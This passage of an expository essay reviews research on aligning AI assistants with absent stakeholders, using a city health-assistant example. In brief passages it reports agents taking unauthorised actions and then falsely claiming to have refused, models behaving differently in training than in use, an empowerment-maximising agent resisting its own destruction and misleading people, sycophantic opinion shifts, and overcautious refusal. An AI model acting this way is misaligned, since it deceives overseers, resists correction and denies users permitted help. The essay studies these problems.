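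A simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with one of the trained assistants as with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained one's. All the problems came from programming competitions.

A health assistant trained this way might fill in an appointment form but stop before deciding whom to tell. However, the method depends on what the model can predict. If most families in the training data told their relatives everything, the assistant might treat disclosure as routine, and it would then be most likely to overstep with families whose customs were unusual.

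Ellis and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same objective to increase an assistant's own power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the agent's own empowerment, meaning how far its actions influence its surroundings. Designers therefore have to specify whose empowerment they are increasing.

Tests of recent language-model agents suggest that they often act when they should hold back. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents took some unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong recipient, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous and 8.4% on the other tasks. It also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so completion rates are weak evidence of which model is safe. *AgentAbstain*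 (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals in Turner and colleagues' penalty with scores from weaker models. In a text-based game, this penalty cut a language model's ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing its reward.

### When one person's options reduce another's

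If the assistant tells the daughter about her father's illness, she can plan his care, but he can no longer keep it private. A penalty on changes to either person's options counts her gain and his loss alike, so it discourages telling her without settling whose interest should come first.

Alamdari and colleagues illustrated the problem with three agents heading for an exit. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. When the first agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

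Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often helping one person harms a bystander. They trained assistants to help a user on 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids that each contained a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over events than when the assistant acted at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do and how its designers defined helping.

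The definition mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of grids, while one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance. The assistant also did harm by omission. In one grid, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner the user had no reason to visit, and the assistant never moved the box. Absent stakeholders are likely to suffer similar neglect, since nobody present has a reason to attend to their needs.

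In 106 grids, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding it for the combined empowerment of user and bystander raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is hard when some of them have not arrived.

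Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, worked out mathematically how an agent might combine the power of many people. Their work is theoretical so far. If Iₕ is person *h*'s power in bits, the combined power at a given moment is:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 2, and treat each of the city's four groups as one person who can freely choose between two rules for its own patients, giving each group one bit of power. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so P is 0. If group D loses its choice, its term rises to 1, and P falls below 0 however much power the other three gain.

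Under the same formula, a new group's arrival can lower P even when nobody loses anything. Before group D came, the sum was 3 × ¼ and P was about 0.42. D's arrival lowers P to 0. An agent that maximised P and could influence who moved to the city would have a reason to keep newcomers out. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach is likely to run into problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human.

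Some of the agent's predicted behaviour would suit the city. The agent would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask once and then obey. But it would also tend to prevent people from destroying it, and it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them achieve their goals.

### Who chooses the goals

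Random auxiliary goals work on a grid because the designers have already listed everything that can differ between situations, including whether the vase is whole. That list affects whose values are protected, even though picking goals at random seems to spare designers that choice. If the first auxiliary goal in the vase example had been to stand in the bottom-right square, whether or not the vase was broken, the penalty for breaking it would have fallen from 0.335 to 0.007, and the robot would have gone straight through.

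The city's designers would face this problem when they described a conversation to the assistant. If the description recorded who was ill but not who knew about it, no number of random goals would protect a secret. The description would also have to record whether the patient had agreed, because some people object to disclosure without consent even when the patient would have told the relative anyway. It would probably omit any moral concern the designers had never heard of, and such concerns are a large part of what group D might bring.

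Empowerment has a related weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020. It measures how many outcomes someone can reliably bring about, regardless of which ones. An assistant could take away a patient's ability to keep a diagnosis private, offer a choice of three appointment times instead, and count the exchange as an improvement.

The weight on caution, λ, is also a value judgment. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task if finishing ended the run, because ending it removed every other option. With a high λ, the health assistant would refuse nearly every relative, which would disadvantage those who look after someone at home.

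Almost all the evidence for keeping unknown later goals attainable comes from simulated worlds whose designers could list every relevant fact. The tests with language models mostly measure whether an agent respects its current user's wishes. In a closer test for the city, designers would train several assistants on the views of groups A, B and C, let each handle the same simulated requests from relatives, and only then reveal group D's view. They could count how many of group D's secrets each assistant had already disclosed, and how many relatives it had turned away to protect the rest.

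## Whether an AI system's values can be revised later

Once the city learns group D's view, it will want to act on it. It can rewrite the rule about relatives, retrain the model, or try to undo what the assistant has already done. Experiments suggest that retraining sometimes changes less than designers intend. The effects to undo include the secrets that relatives have learned and any change in what residents think about medical secrets. Such a change would also affect the next revision, because the city will ask the same residents what the new rule should be.

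### Retraining the model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. The last stage, preference optimisation, uses judgments about which of two answers is better, like those the city's raters make.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the last two stages of training changed the opinions that models expressed. They trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them at intervals with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

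Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and most of it came early. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised its probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

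Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the models' opinions much less, although some changes were not trivial. With an algorithm called SimPO, for example, support for climate action rose by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the effect was weak because of the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in length or tone but expressed much the same values. They therefore generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it.

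The results depended on the algorithm. Training that favoured support for immigration raised one model's support by 0.53 with DPO and by 0.15 with SimPO. It had no effect with PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model, but weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. When DPO was used to train a model against an opinion it already expressed, the opinion changed only partly.

The city could easily collect the wrong comparisons. Suppose its raters compare two answers that both tell a daughter the diagnosis, one of them more kindly. Thousands of these comparisons would teach the assistant to be kind, but not whether to tell her. To change what the assistant discloses, the raters need pairs of answers that differ in what they disclose, and the designers probably also need new example answers.

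Similar evidence comes from much larger models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had gone through further training. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions.

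This makes changing the example answers a promising way to revise a model, but deleting the bad ones may not be enough. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that models often keep an unwanted trait after developers remove the examples that display it. Even if the city deleted every example in which the assistant told a relative something, it would still have to test whether the assistant had stopped doing so.

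A revised model may also revert to its earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved copies of several Llama models at three points during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss, which is lower when a model imitates its examples better. For one model, the loss was 0.167 going from the last copy back to the first and 0.235 going forward. But some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

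In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most training on safe examples scored best at first, but deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training. Ji and colleagues argue that fine-tuning uses very little data compared with pre-training, so any further training disturbs the effects of fine-tuning much more than those of pre-training.

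If the city retrains its assistant to follow the consent rule and six months later trains it to handle new appointment forms, the later training could weaken the rule even though it has nothing to do with relatives. The largest models in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, so the strength of the effect in current systems is unclear, but repeating the disclosure tests after each update would be a simple precaution. Some models have also behaved differently during training than in use, which would make any revision harder to verify.

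### Effects that remain in people

Even revising the model perfectly would not reverse the influence it has already had on users. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences, and each moved its users toward its own principles. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how far they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

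A smaller experiment found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with secret instructions then tried to change some of the ratings. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, acts on which the chatbot had urged leniency were rated 7.5 on average before the conversation, 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably had not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

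The chatbots in both studies had instructions to argue for a position, and nobody followed the participants for longer than about two weeks. A health assistant that answers relatives' questions would probably have less influence in each conversation, but it would have many more of them. If it regularly mentions that families cope better when they know, some residents may come to agree. A consultation a year later would then find less support for changing the rule.

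### A simulation of users and their assistants

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind studied what happens when people and their assistants keep influencing each other. They simulated a population in which everyone has a personal assistant, and represented values as positions in a many-dimensional space. V is the user's current values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E, the "environment", is the set of values that would serve the user best in society as it currently is.

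At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way toward the user's current values:

$$M(t+1) = M(t) + l\,[V(t) - M(t)]$$

The assistant's learning rate, *l*, sets how large a part. The user's values change at the same time:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + a\,[M(t) - V(t)] + w\,[E(t) - V(t)] + s\,[N(t) - V(t)] + \text{noise}$$

The term with *a* is the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength", meaning how strongly conversation with the assistant draws the user toward the assistant's estimate. The term with *w* is what the user learns from their own experience of society. N is the average of the user's neighbours' values, *s* is the strength of the neighbours' influence, and the noise represents the user trying out new views at random.

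The assistant's influence holds users back because its estimate is an average of their past values. The size of the effect is easiest to see with a single user, no neighbours and no noise. Suppose the environment moves at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the user's values and the assistant's estimate move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The estimate moves by *l* times its distance from the user, so it must trail the user by *v*/*l*. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by *av*/*l* at each step. To keep moving at speed *v* despite this, the user has to learn enough from experience to cover both amounts:

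$$w \times \text{lag} = v + \frac{av}{l}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{l}\right)$$

With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.05, the estimate trails the user by 0.2. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by 0.1 at each step, ten times as far as the environment moves. The user ends up 1.1 behind the environment, compared with 0.1 without the assistant.

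Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result by measuring both positions relative to the moving environment and solving for where these distances stop changing. Their formula, (*a* + *l*)*v*/(*lw*), is the one above, rearranged. They also prove that when everyone faces the same environment, neighbours' influence does not affect how the population's average values change over time, so the single user also represents the average member of a large population.

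The lag is sensitive to the settings:

| Setting | User's lag |
|---|---|
| No influence from the assistant | 0.1 |
| The example above | 1.1 |
| The assistant learns ten times as fast (*l* = 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Half of what the user learns about society comes through the assistant | 2.4 |

The last row uses an extension in which the assistant filters the user's information. The user then sees a mixture of the real environment and the assistant's outdated estimate, so learning from experience corrects less of the error.

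The elevenfold increase in the example comes partly from its assumptions. In the paper's default settings, *a* and *l* are both 0.1, so the assistant only doubles the lag. The example also assumes a steady drift in one direction, which is the worst case for anything that relies on the past. By default, the simulated environment takes each step in a random direction, so many of the steps cancel out. With random steps and the example's other numbers, the assistant would make the user's typical distance from the environment about three times as large.

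The paper also proves that under steady drift, any increase in alignment strength makes the outcome worse, so the best fixed level is as close to zero as possible. This result follows largely from how the simulation defines alignment strength. The assistant carries out tasks equally well at every level of *a*, and a higher *a* only draws the user toward the past. A real assistant that respected its user's values more closely would presumably also bring some benefits, so the proof alone doesn't show that aligning assistants with their users is a mistake.

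### The trust trap

Users in the simulation stop relying on an assistant that misunderstands them. The probability that they use it depends on the distance between their values and its estimate:

$$P = e^{-5\,|V - M|^2}$$

This doesn't prevent the user from falling behind the environment, because the user's reliance depends on the distance between the assistant's estimate and the user's values. In the example, that distance is only 0.2, so the user relies on the assistant 82% of the time, even though the estimate and the user's values are both far behind the environment. The distance equals *v*/*l*, which doesn't depend on *a*, so a more influential assistant leaves its user further behind without losing any of the user's trust. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "trust trap".

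The trap is harmful in the simulation because the assistant acts on its own estimate, which is 1.3 behind the environment. The paper scores how well people's values serve them, with 1 being perfect. At the default sensitivity, the user and assistant together score about 0.04, while the user alone would score 0.98.

Flattery makes it harder for users to stop relying on an assistant whose values don't match theirs. A user would normally rely on an assistant whose values were 1 unit from their own less than 1% of the time, but would rely on it 61% of the time if flattery hid nine tenths of the mismatch.

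The main simulations had 1,000 users, 60 dimensions of value and usually 10,000 steps. Stronger alignment reduced users' final scores when the environment drifted and slowed their recovery after a sudden shift. When the environment jumped by 0.8, recovery times rose sharply for assistants with *a* above 0.25 and *l* below 0.1. In another run, the environment jumped by 1.5 after 30 of 150 steps. Users with *a* at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with *a* at 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using their assistants heavily.

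Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but they prove in an appendix that the effect of a single shock always fades in the basic version of the simulation, so lock-in here means slow recovery. With the example's numbers, a user with the assistant would take about 69 steps to get halfway to the new environment after a sudden shift, compared with 7 without it. How serious this delay is depends on what happens during it, and the steps have no fixed length in days or years.

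Two extensions bear more directly on decisions that developers make for other people. In one, the assistant's estimate also moves toward a fixed set of values that the developer has chosen, such as a written constitution. Suppose two groups would be best served by values at +1 and −1, the developer's values are at 0, and the assistant gives the developer's values as much weight as the user's. With the example's other numbers and no contact between the groups, the groups would settle at about +0.29 and −0.29. If the developer later moved its values by 1, each group would eventually move by 0.71 in the same direction. If the developer then asked users whether they liked the revision, their answers would partly reflect the developer's own influence.

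In the other extension, institutions follow public opinion, so society changes more slowly when people lag behind. If institutions move toward the average person's values at a rate of 0.1 per step, and people's assistants don't influence them, society changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. With the influential assistants from the example, it changes at a twelfth of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

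### What adaptive alignment changes

The paper's proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence when its user is far from the environment:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\eta\, a\,|V - E|^2 + \kappa\,(a_{\text{target}} - a)$$

The first term lowers *a* in proportion to the user's squared distance from the environment, and the second moves it back toward its normal level. η and κ set the speeds of the two terms. If η and κ are equal and the normal level is 0.8, *a* settles at 0.4 for an assistant whose user stays 1 unit away. The assistant's influence returns as the user catches up.

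In a simulated shock, users whose assistants kept *a* fixed at 0.8 stayed near their old values, while those with adaptive assistants moved toward the new environment. Lowering *a* alone left the assistant's estimate near the user's old values, and the assistant began to pull the user back toward them once *a* recovered. Raising the assistant's learning rate during the shock, so that the estimate kept up, largely solved this problem.

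However, the assistant has to know E, which the programmers supply in the simulation. The city's nearest equivalent would be a disclosure rule that suits everyone, including group D, but the city doesn't know what that rule is, which is why it needs a consultation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. A surge of complaints about disclosures might be one, but only for people who are present and know they can complain.

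The simulation also assumes that moving toward the environment is good. If a society began to persecute a minority, an adaptive assistant would do less to preserve users' older, more tolerant values just when those values could protect people. The paper says that its model can't distinguish harmful change from useful adaptation. The city therefore still needs someone to judge whether a shift in opinion is a reason to revise the rule.

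Raising the assistant's learning rate permanently is simpler, because the assistant then only needs to know what its user currently thinks. In the example, a tenfold increase cuts the lag from 1.1 to 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth, and an assistant that quickly adopts its user's latest opinion may also just be giving in. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) distinguishes revising a position for a reason from revising it under pressure. In the paper's small test on contested moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved toward the user's view and seldom revised their answers on good grounds. For example, a daughter who insists three times that she has a right to know has not given the assistant a new reason to tell her.

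For absent stakeholders, the most important omission is that nobody enters or leaves the simulated population. Suppose a newcomer's values matched the environment exactly when they began using the assistant from the example. The same equations suggest that within about 90 steps they would be half as far behind as everyone else. Newcomers are therefore most informative when they arrive, so the city should interview group D before its members start using the assistant.

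The numbers throughout illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how real people behave. Everyone in the simulation is also equally easy to influence, whereas real people vary a great deal. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched sides to agree with an AI response in 21% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22%.

### Evidence of feedback loops

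Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a loop of this kind in records of real conversations. They began with a mathematical model in which many people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own observations and consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

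Whether this ends badly depends on the number of people, *n*, and on the weight that each side gives to the other's view compared with its own. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group is certain to miss the truth when

$$n\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone's estimate eventually becomes correct. The condition may be harder to meet in large groups than it looks, because people tend to give each individual's view less weight as a group grows.

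In the model by Qiu and colleagues, the error is permanent above the threshold, whereas people in the DeepMind simulation always recover from a shock. The two models treat confidence differently. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people become more certain with every round, until new observations have almost no effect on them, while users in the DeepMind simulation keep learning from experience at the same rate. Which model is closer to real users probably varies by topic. For example, a resident's view of medical secrecy may be more open to new experience than their religion.

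Qiu and colleagues also ran four simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In all four, opinions started out varied and ended up close together near one extreme. However, these were language models imitating people, and they had no new evidence to learn from.

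The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If models learn from their users and influence them in turn, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a version trained on newer data replaces an old one.

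On the main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The evidence from version changes was stronger. The trend turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on those dates suggests that the new versions contributed to it. But when the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, the fall on the main measure was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). All six measures declined for these users, and two of the declines were significant.

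Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it may be even weaker support for claims about values. They measure which moral and political subjects people raise, not what people believe about them. A user who stops asking about abortion and starts asking about tax has not necessarily changed their mind about either. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI trained the newer versions on conversations like these.

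A system can influence a group in this way even if it never learns from its users. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange messages through an AI system with a fixed bias, and the effect of that bias grows as they form their opinions together. If the city's assistant drafted residents' messages to one another, freezing its values would not prevent this.

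### When different groups train different assistants

Feedback can also come from only some of the people a system affects. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people choose an assistant that suits their politics, the assistant learns from them, and the next users sort themselves even more strongly. It cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

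To test the next link in the loop, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on American opinion surveys. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican. They then compared the models' answers to 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly:

| Model | Questions answered differently |
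|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% |

The average difference matched the audience's politics in all five runs for each model. Gentler training had much less effect, with differences of 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the study did not compare models trained separately on the same feedback. The 90% audiences were also deliberately extreme, so the figures don't show how far commercial assistants have diverged.

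In the city, group D's members might dislike the open rule and switch to another company's assistant. Feedback would then come only from the residents who stayed, and retraining on it would entrench the open rule. The rule could appear more popular every year even if nobody changed their mind.

Törnberg and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which each model learns partly from the whole population instead of only from its own audience. When each model learned only from its own audience, the two models disagreed on 31.9% of new questions. They disagreed on 16.9% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. These figures come from a single series of runs with one very small model, but it is plausible that feedback from the whole population reduces disagreement.

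The city could apply the idea by paying a random sample of residents to rate answers, including people who have stopped using the assistant or never started. That would bring in members of group D who had left for a competitor. But if they make up only 5% of residents, a representative sample would give them only 5% of the ratings. The designers would have to decide whether a question about a patient's secrets should depend on a head count.

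## Experiments with stand-ins for people who cannot be asked

Paying a random sample of residents to rate answers can include people who have stopped using the assistant, but not people who have yet to move to the city or be born. Someone has to speak for them if their views are to count now. A stand-in might push the people present to respect an interest they know about but would rather ignore. It might also tell them what the absent people want, if they don't already know. Experiments in economics have mostly tested whether stand-ins can exert that pressure, while experiments with language models have mostly tested whether they can supply that information.

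### Leaving something for the next group

Absent people would need a stand-in less if the people present already looked after their interests. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) measured how far people do this for those who come after them, using the "intergenerational goods game". Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units worth money, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills and passes to five new players. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

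Sixty-eight percent of the players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Eighteen of the 20 games continued to a second generation, but only four of those pools had refilled. Two pools were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. A single greedy player can cause this. If four people take 10 units each and one takes 20, the total is 60, which is 10 more than five fair shares.

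In another 20 games, the five players voted on how much each should take, and each received the median of the amounts voted for. Every pool lasted until its game ended.

Part of the improvement is arithmetic. If 68% of people are moderate, a random group of five has only about a 15% chance of containing no greedy player, but an 81% chance of containing at least three moderate players, who then control the median. Behaviour also changed under voting, with 88% of players choosing 10 or fewer, which raises the chance of a moderate majority to 99%. Hauser and colleagues think many people hold back only if they expect others to, and that a vote reassures them because everyone in a generation takes the same amount. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre left open whether voting had made people feel more responsible for the future or had given confidence to those who already felt responsible.

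Voting still worked fairly well when players had to give up more to show restraint, but only if the result bound everyone. In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5% of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. The city would have a similar problem if its panel set a disclosure rule for the public clinics while private clinics used an assistant with no such rule.

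The game suggests that most people will give up a good deal for strangers who can't repay them. But players know that their successors want money, while the people deciding about the assistant don't know what group D thinks about medical secrets and can't find out through goodwill alone.

The goodwill may also be weaker towards outsiders. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to later members of their own group, and more selfish choices when the benefits would go to another group. The second experiment defined the groups by Japanese and Chinese nationality. In the city, a vote among groups A, B and C might therefore protect their own grandchildren better than it protects group D.

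### Speaking for an imagined generation

*When money is not enough* (2026) describes two large experiments in which participants who knew that their choices would affect a later generation used a shared resource more sustainably. Moderate payments for sustainable use did not work on their own. "Future design", a research programme led by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, goes further by having someone argue on behalf of later generations.

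In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues had groups of three students in Japan choose whether to divide 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen among themselves. Taking the larger sum left 900 yen less for every later group. In some sessions, one of the three drew a card with an instruction to negotiate for the benefit of later groups, but was still paid from the present group's money.

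Seven of the 25 groups without a stand-in chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one. The groups with a stand-in also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average instead of three and a half, and more often ended the discussion still divided. About 30% of the stand-ins ended up favouring the option that harmed the people they spoke for. The evidence is weaker than 60 independent groups would provide, because the groups played in 12 sequences and each could see the earlier choices in its sequence on a whiteboard.

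Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, analysed a similar game with 396 residents of Dhaka, Bangladesh. Appointing one member of each group as "minister of future" made no difference, probably because most participants put themselves first. In a separate test of how they would divide money with a stranger, only about 23% qualified as prosocial, compared with about 60% of the Japanese students.

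A more demanding exercise worked much better. All three members first imagined that they were the next group and discussed what they would ask the present group to do. They then made the real choice as the present group, with an anonymous vote if it differed from their request.

| Share of groups choosing the sustainable option | No stand-in | One member speaks for later groups | Everyone first imagines being the next group |
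|---|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues, Japan | 28% | 60% | not tested |
| Shahrier and colleagues, Dhaka | 31% | 29% | 81% |

Even among groups with no prosocial member, 80% chose the sustainable option after the exercise, compared with 4% of those with a minister. However, the researchers ran the exercise in 2016, more than a year after the other two versions, so the participants may have differed in other ways. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tried the exercise with people who decided alone and found a smaller effect.

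Results outside these games are mixed. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese survey, with 950 valid responses, that asked half the respondents to answer as members of a future generation. This made them 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax, although their choice cost them nothing. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which the same approach did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

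Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or AI-written letters describing those climates, from a future stranger or from their own future child. Among the 1,654 parents who read about both climates, the letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. Of these parents, 659 had received the report, 515 one kind of letter and 480 the other, which suggests that fewer people finished the letters and makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Still, reading a stand-in's message seems to have less effect than having to argue on a successor's behalf.

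None of these experiments tested whether a stand-in knew what absent people wanted. The instructions in Japan told the stand-in to maximise later groups' benefits, which everyone could count in yen. A critique of this kind of work, *rethinking future generations*, objects that people who use such methods assume future people will want what present people want. If the city asked a member of group A to speak for newcomers, that person might sincerely argue that newcomers would want their families to know everything.

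### Learning from a voter's record

A computer model could avoid this if it learned from the absent person's own choices. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who made 50 decisions in a row with five options each. Some voters missed some rounds. The voting rules were meant to treat both groups fairly over time.

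Each option is scored on several criteria, and voters weight the criteria differently. A delegate estimates its voter's weights from the options the voter approved in the past. Suppose a delegate estimates that a resident gives privacy a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2, and the resident approves any option with a weighted score above 0.5. A new booking system that scores 0.9 for privacy and 0.1 for speed gets 0.74, so the delegate approves it. A system that scores 0.2 for privacy and 0.9 for speed gets 0.34, so the delegate does not approve it.

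Absences made most of the voting rules less fair. Some voters went longer without an outcome they approved of, and influence became more unequal. Delegates usually brought both measures back to about their levels under full turnout, and the results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds. When voters almost never took part, the delegates had too little to learn from.

Leaving an absent voter's ballot blank can also give that voter too much power later. Under one of the rules, Perpetual Consensus, everyone's weight rises by 1 each round, and the rule then deducts weight from those who approved of the winner. With 20 voters, the weights always add up to 20. A voter who starts with a weight of 1 and misses ten rounds returns with 11, while the other 19 average about 0.5. If the city entered group D on the electoral roll ten rounds before it arrived, its members could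 dominate the first vote they attended. Delegates would prevent this by voting, and so using up weight, in the meantime, but nobody could train them because group D has no record.

The simulation also makes learning easier than it would be with real people, because its voters choose by almost the same formula that the delegates try to fit, and their preferences never change. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences do change. For example, a delegate trained on last year's votes would miss a change in a patient's preferences after a diagnosis.

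In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models descriptions of voters in real elections and compared the models' ballots with the voters' own. Agreement was 84.5% for American national elections, where the choice was between two sides. It was far lower for a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend public money, where residents could choose among many projects. When projects were compared in pairs, agreement was about 28% in a survey before the vote and 6% in the vote itself.

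The winning projects were much easier to reproduce than the ballots. Under voting methods designed to represent people proportionally, agreement on the outcome averaged about 70%. Majumdar and colleagues then treated some residents as abstainers because their survey answers suggested they might abstain. Giving AI representatives to 94 of the 126 residents with little political engagement restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement than giving them to randomly chosen residents.

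The voting method accounts for much of this result. Under one of the proportional methods, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same when 80% of voters abstained, since cheap projects need little support to win. The "abstainers" had in fact voted, which allowed the researchers to check the AI ballots. People who don't vote may differ from them, and some abstain on purpose. Majumdar and colleagues do not recommend replacing voters with AI.

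A vote on playgrounds can still reach the right result with many wrong ballots, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. Errors in the assistant's decisions about particular patients don't cancel out this way. If it wrongly guesses that a father would want his daughter to know his secret, it reveals the secret to her, however accurate its guesses are on average.

### How well models predict individuals

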